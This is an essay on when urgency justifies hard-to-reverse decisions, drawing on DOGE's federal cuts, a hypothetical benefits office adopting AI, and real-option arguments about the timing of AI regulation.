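In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Michael Ryan of the World Health Organization told reporters that "speed trumps perfection" in an emergency. His argument is strongest when a threat grows faster as it gets larger. If infections double every three days, a health service that spends nine days checking its plan will face eight times as many infections. Decision-makers need evidence of how fast the threat is growing and whether the proposed step would slow it. A problem that is large but stable, such as an old backlog, doesn't justify the same haste.

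Software flaws can become dangerous within hours. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in a programming language that most websites use, and word leaks out before the fix is ready. Attackers using AI might exploit the flaw before a website's owner can install the fix. She could limit access to her site until she installs it.

Limiting access is quick, and the owner can undo it once she has installed the fix. A thief who copied her users' data would keep it for good. She doesn't need proof that an attack is coming, because if the fear turns out to be exaggerated, she loses only some visitors for a short time.

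Urgency and reversibility conflict only when every step that is fast enough is also hard to undo. This happened during the Great Fire of London in 1666, when people blew up houses with gunpowder to clear gaps that the flames couldn't cross. No gentler method would have worked in time. In 1906, people in San Francisco tried the same thing with dynamite and started new fires. A permanent step can be necessary in an emergency, but people in a hurry can also be wrong about whether it will work.

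A benefits office will rarely face an emergency that requires a step it cannot undo. If criminals start using stolen identities to claim benefits, the office can hold suspicious new claims for two days while a caseworker phones the claimants. It doesn't need to hand every decision to an AI system and dismiss the caseworkers, which would take months and leave nobody to make the calls.

### What an emergency permits

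The American Institute for Conservation's 2025 draft code has an emergency clause that would let a conservator act without consent only to reduce the risk of further damage, and she would have to report and ask for consent afterwards. If a burst pipe soaked a box of letters and she couldn't reach the owner, she could freeze them to stop mould from growing, but she couldn't bleach out old stains to make them look better.

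The clause doesn't require the emergency step to be reversible. If the conservator does something permanent and the owner later refuses consent, the refusal can't undo it. But a step that only stops further damage, such as freezing, usually leaves most later choices open. A benefits office could adopt the same rule. If a cyberattack locked its files, it could pay everyone the same amount as last month, tell the ministry what it had done, and correct the amounts later, though it would probably never recover every overpayment. The rule wouldn't allow it to use the attack to justify a reorganisation it had wanted for years.

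This rule is harder to apply when the emergency never ends. The ethicist Tristan Katz (2025) argues in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* that wild animals face such an emergency. Most of them die young, from causes such as hunger, disease and predators. Katz thinks the scale of this suffering makes helping them urgent, and that the risk of making things worse doesn't by itself justify doing nothing, since things are already so bad.

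Katz still wants to be careful about changes that nobody can reverse. Species, soils and water are like the pieces of a Lego set, which people may one day know how to put together better, but only if they haven't lost the pieces. Katz therefore subtracts an "irreversibility premium" from the value of any intervention:

value = expected benefit to animals − λ × irreversibility premium

λ is the risk of causing irreversible changes, and the premium is the expected cost of losing future choices. Suppose the premium is 200. Removing the predators from a region might have an expected benefit of 50 but a 20% risk of permanent damage, which leaves a value of 10. Giving the animals contraceptives might have an expected benefit of only 20 but a 1% risk, which leaves 18.

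Katz therefore rules out eradicating most predators for the foreseeable future, but is open to some uses of gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because most offspring inherit them. One type dies out after a set number of generations, and scientists could try it first in a small, contained area. They could also release a second gene drive to reverse the first, but this wouldn't bring back a species that had already gone extinct. Katz admits that nobody has the data to calculate the premium, so for now people would have to rely on best guesses.

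The benefits office is closer to Katz's case than to the burst pipe, because a backlog can last for years. The director shouldn't wait for certainty while people lose their homes, but she can begin with whatever helps them most for the least risk of permanent loss. She might hire temporary staff to clear the simplest claims well before she introduces an AI system that refuses claims.

### A government in a hurry

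The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) shows how people use urgency to justify large changes. President Trump created it in January 2025, and Elon Musk led it in practice. At a cabinet meeting on 26 February, Musk said the country would go bankrupt without deep cuts, and that his team had to save $4 billion a day until the end of September. He admitted they would make mistakes, but promised to fix them very quickly. His argument for moving fast therefore depended on the cuts being easy to reverse.

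In mid-February the Energy Department dismissed up to 350 people at the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, according to the Associated Press. Within days it withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals, but its managers had trouble reaching some of the staff because their email had already been shut off.

Other mistakes took much longer to fix. In September, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, asked hundreds of dismissed employees to come back. The Associated Press reported that they had spent about seven months on paid leave, and that the agency had sometimes run up high costs by staying in buildings after their leases had ended. Musk's own example of a quick repair was Ebola prevention, which he said his team had cancelled by accident and restored immediately, but officials told The Washington Post that much of the work hadn't resumed. The government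 also cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, its foreign aid agency, after a six-week review. Restoring a grant later wouldn't make up for the months a patient had gone without medicine.

ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and marked more than 2,000 as "munchable". It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. People were supposed to check the results, and Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should simply follow the program's output. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts, but couldn't establish how many of those decisions were due to the AI. The program produced a list quickly,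 but people still needed time to find out what each contract was for.

The Social Security Administration added checks after it had been told that fraud was widespread among people claiming by phone. Nextgov/FCW reported in May that the checks had covered more than 110,000 claims and found two that were probably fraudulent. The checks had also slowed retirement claims by a quarter. A trial on a few thousand claims could have shown that the threat was much smaller than people had said.

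Journalists look for mistakes, so these cases don't establish what share of the cuts were wrong. Even so, the claim of urgency was weak. The national debt had built up over decades, and a three-month review wouldn't have bankrupted the country. DOGE's supporters had a better argument for speed, which was that opponents in Congress, the courts and the agencies would have blocked slower cuts. They may well have been right that the opportunity was closing. But in that case the purpose of the hurry was to act before the people whose job was to check the cuts could stop them, and anyone who argues for speed on those grounds should do so openly.

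### Questions to ask before hurrying

Suppose a minister tells the director to move every claim to the AI system by March and close the old office, because the backlog is a national emergency. She could reply with some questions:

- How many people does each month of delay harm, and how many of them would this step help?
- What exactly will be impossible after March, who set the date, and what would it cost to move it?
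- If somebody else acts first, does the public lose anything, or only the office?
- Is the problem growing, and how soon would the step slow it down?
- Could a step that is just as fast be easier to undo?
- Who will review the decision afterwards, and what could they still change?

The minister may have good answers to the first four. If 10 claimants a month are losing homes that a quicker decision would save, and the backlog grows by a tenth each month, the director should act before March. But she could have the AI system approve the simplest claims from next week, send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, and keep the old office open. Claimants would get their money just as soon, so urgency would not justify closing the office.

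## Does the value of waiting also apply to AI rules?

Like the director of the benefits office, legislators who write rules for AI can act on what they know now or wait and learn more. Both people who want fewer rules and people who want more have used the economics of waiting to support their case.

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) thinks regulators often have reason to wait when technology moves faster than the law, a gap that is commonly seen as a worry. They hold what he calls a "regulatory real option", because they can use their authority now or keep it until they know where the problems are.

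Rinehart adds that waiting wouldn't leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. There are also court cases on discrimination and powers to protect consumers and recall products. Existing law limits harm while legislators wait, but only if somebody enforces it. The Australian government ran Robodebt for four years even though it was unlawful.

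In their Harvard Kennedy School working paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) also treat regulation as a real option, but they lean towards caution because the harm from AI could be "near-existential". They describe a rule as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Rinehart's argument relies mainly on the option to delay. If legislators can also revise or abandon a rule easily, they can pass it now and still act on what they learn, just as the director can deploy an AI system and keep a fallback.

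Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works badly when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. One alternative Gibson and Tang discuss is break-even analysis, which calculates how much good a rule would have to do to be worth its cost. For example, a rule that costs $10 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Legislators would still have to judge whether the rule could reduce the risk that much.

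### Collingridge's dilemma

Rinehart assumes that legislators will still be able to use their option later. David Collingridge gave a reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become "costly and slow". In 1908, governments could have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today people know about these problems, but so much depends on cars that changing them is hard.

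Legislators who wait therefore learn more, but acting on what they learn becomes more disruptive. A ban on AI systems that refuse benefit claims might end a few pilots if it passed this year, but in ten years it might leave hundreds of offices with no staff who can decide claims.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it soon and at low cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his argument. They list the warning signs of an inflexible technology that he found in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle: long lead times,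 large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

A single national AI system for every benefits office would have most of the warning signs. Short contracts with several suppliers would have fewer, though the offices would lose some economies of scale. Legislators can apply the same test to the AI rules they write. A licensing agency with 500 inspectors takes years to set up and is hard to close, whereas a requirement to report errors annually is easy to repeal.

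Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of which mistakes to expect. In 1908, for example, nobody could have drawn up a budget for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy also points out that every decision closes some options and opens others, so counting options is pointless unless people can predict, to some extent, which ones they will want.

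This is a good objection to Collingridge's claim that people are deciding in ignorance, but a weaker one to his advice. Croy accepts that ignorance is usually partial, citing the electric car in 1990, whose effects people could forecast far better than those of the car in 1908. AI in a benefits office is more like the electric car, because Robodebt and Phoenix have already shown some of the ways automated payments go wrong and roughly what it costs to fix them.

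### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, look for a way to wait without letting the option lapse. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, and they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
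- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to handle its benefits and risks.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Rinehart's essay doesn't deal with the last assumption. If a government needs three years to recruit and train people who can test advanced AI, and starts only when the danger is obvious, it will have the legal power to act for three years before it can use that power competently.

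Winter and Bullock recommend that the companies building the most advanced models report safety information to the government and publish the less sensitive parts. The law would protect employees who report a serious danger, even if their company has broken no rule. Governments would pay for more testing and hire more experts. Legislators could also write if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs.

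They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update a definition faster. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best models of the time after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another bill to change the figure.

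Winter and Bullock say that these measures would put only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Companies didn't object to the basic idea when the government asked for comments, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. Doing the testing described in the emails would take more work than sending them. Winter and Bullock also concede that audits would cost more than reports, and that badly designed reporting rules could hold back innovation.

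The flexible definitions probably have greater drawbacks than the essay acknowledges. Rinehart observes that when a regulator keeps its options open, companies experience this as uncertainty. A start-up that an agency exempts this year can't be sure it will be exempt next year. Winter and Bullock themselves think the $100 million figure was probably there to reassure small companies, and a definition that the agency can update removes that reassurance.

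They are also willing to spend almost any amount of public money, because they think even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost many times over. That reasoning holds if the benefit is preventing a catastrophe, but not if it is only a slightly smoother transition.

The essay is more persuasive on decisions not to regulate, which can also be hard to reverse. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock thought Congress was unlikely to lift such a ban or replace the state laws with a federal one, because it passes few laws (27 in 2023). A later draft bill from one Republican and one Democrat would override state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

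### When nobody notices that it is time

Bullock (2026), summarising the proposal in the online publication AI Frontiers, accepted that people may disagree about when AI has become advanced enough to need regulating. A reader commented that the moment to act may never be visible, which is a harder problem. For example, one AI system might rank a job applicant 47th instead of 12th, and another might charge a borrower 0.4% more. Nobody sues over either decision, and after enough of them, the results become the baseline for judging the next system.

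An extra 0.4% interest on a $20,000 loan comes to $80 a year, which few borrowers would notice. If 500,000 borrowers pay it, together they lose $40 million a year.

Winter and Bullock's measures address only part of this. The information would come mainly from the few companies that build the most advanced models, and those companies don't know what a bank charges its customers. An if-then rule could help if its condition were a statistic rather than an incident. For example, a regulator might have to investigate whenever a lender's average interest rate for borrowers with the same credit record rises by more than a set amount after the lender adopts AI. Somebody would have to measure the rate before the lender adopts AI. Another reader of AI Frontiers made the related point that regulators can use their option only if the evidence of how a system reached its decisions still exists.

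Legislators can also set a date for reviewing a rule instead of waiting for a signal. In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law that makes state agencies review their rules every five years, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). A legislature could require agencies to review their AI systems on the same schedule.

### Laws and deployments

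Rinehart fears early laws partly because they are hard to undo, and Winter and Bullock agree that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect. But governments have recently dropped or postponed several AI rules without much difficulty.

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in May 2024. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). In May 2026, they replaced it with a lighter law that starts in January 2027, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains that people can still ask for a human review of some decisions, but that many industries are exempt and individuals can't sue.

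The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI but kept most of their substance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the rules excessive and complains that the delay only gives Brussels more time. The rules exempt many systems already in use when they start to apply, so postponing them may also leave more systems permanently exempt.

These changes can be set beside the attempts to remove automated systems:

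| What people tried to undo | Was it in force or in use? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | No | Replaced after two years by a lighter law |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | No | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| US reporting rule for AI companies | No, only proposed | Abandoned |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Only as a pilot | Dropped at almost no further cost |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Yes | Replaced by other AI in about seven months |
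| Canada's Phoenix pay system | Yes | Still in use nine years after its launch |

In these few cases, how easy a law or AI system was to undo seems to depend more on how far other people had adapted to it than on which of the two it was. Nobody had yet had to obey any of the three rules in the table, so the fair comparison is with Amsterdam's pilot, which was also easy to drop. The table therefore doesn't show that laws are easier to undo than deployments. It includes no AI law that had been in force for ten years, with an agency to enforce it and companies organised around it.

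Older laws suggest that such a law could be hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock mention the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which dealt with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once, but Congress has never repealed it. Repealing a law may also not undo the harm it caused. Winter and Bullock think that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing polluted air, and no later reform can reverse those deaths.

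An essay from AEI makes a similar claim about the old rule that a man with a red flag had to walk in front of a road locomotive. According to the essay, people had learned to expect slow vehicles, so after the repeal they didn't get out of the way in time. That is plausible, but faster vehicles would have caused more accidents anyway.

Whether a rule is reversed also depends on who wants it reversed. Companies that find a law expensive can afford to lobby against it, and Colorado retreated after industry criticism, a legal challenge and pressure from the Trump administration. People whose claims an AI system has wrongly refused seldom have lobbyists. But a large company may come to like a law that its smaller rivals struggle to obey, and will then defend it.

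### Comparing the exit costs

Suppose a state legislature is considering a ban on AI systems that refuse benefit claims. It thinks there is a 40% chance that they do more harm than good, and it will know in a year. If it bans good systems, the public loses 10 during that year, and undoing the ban costs L. If it allows bad ones, the public suffers harm of 10, and getting them out of the offices costs D. The ban is the better choice when

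0.4 × (10 + D) > 0.6 × (10 + L).

If removing the systems would cost 40 and undoing the ban would cost 5, waiting has an expected loss of 20 and the ban has one of 9, so the legislature should ban them now. If the costs are swapped, waiting has an expected loss of 6 and the ban has one of 30. A ban makes sense once the chance of harm is above about 23% in the first case and about 77% in the second. Somebody therefore has to estimate both exit costs before the value of keeping options open can favour either regulating or waiting.

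The example also assumes that legislators learn equally fast whether they ban the systems or allow them, an assumption that Gans dropped. Under a complete ban, they might never find out that the ban was a mistake, so they would do better to exempt small pilots. If they allow the systems, they learn little unless offices have to record and report errors.

Legislators can also change the exit costs. An expiry date lowers the cost of undoing a mistaken ban. Alternatively, they could require every office to keep enough caseworkers to take over from the systems. If this cut the cost of removing the systems from 40 to 5, waiting would have an expected loss of 6, compared with 9 for the ban. Legislators could then let the offices go ahead, provided that keeping those caseworkers cost less than 3.
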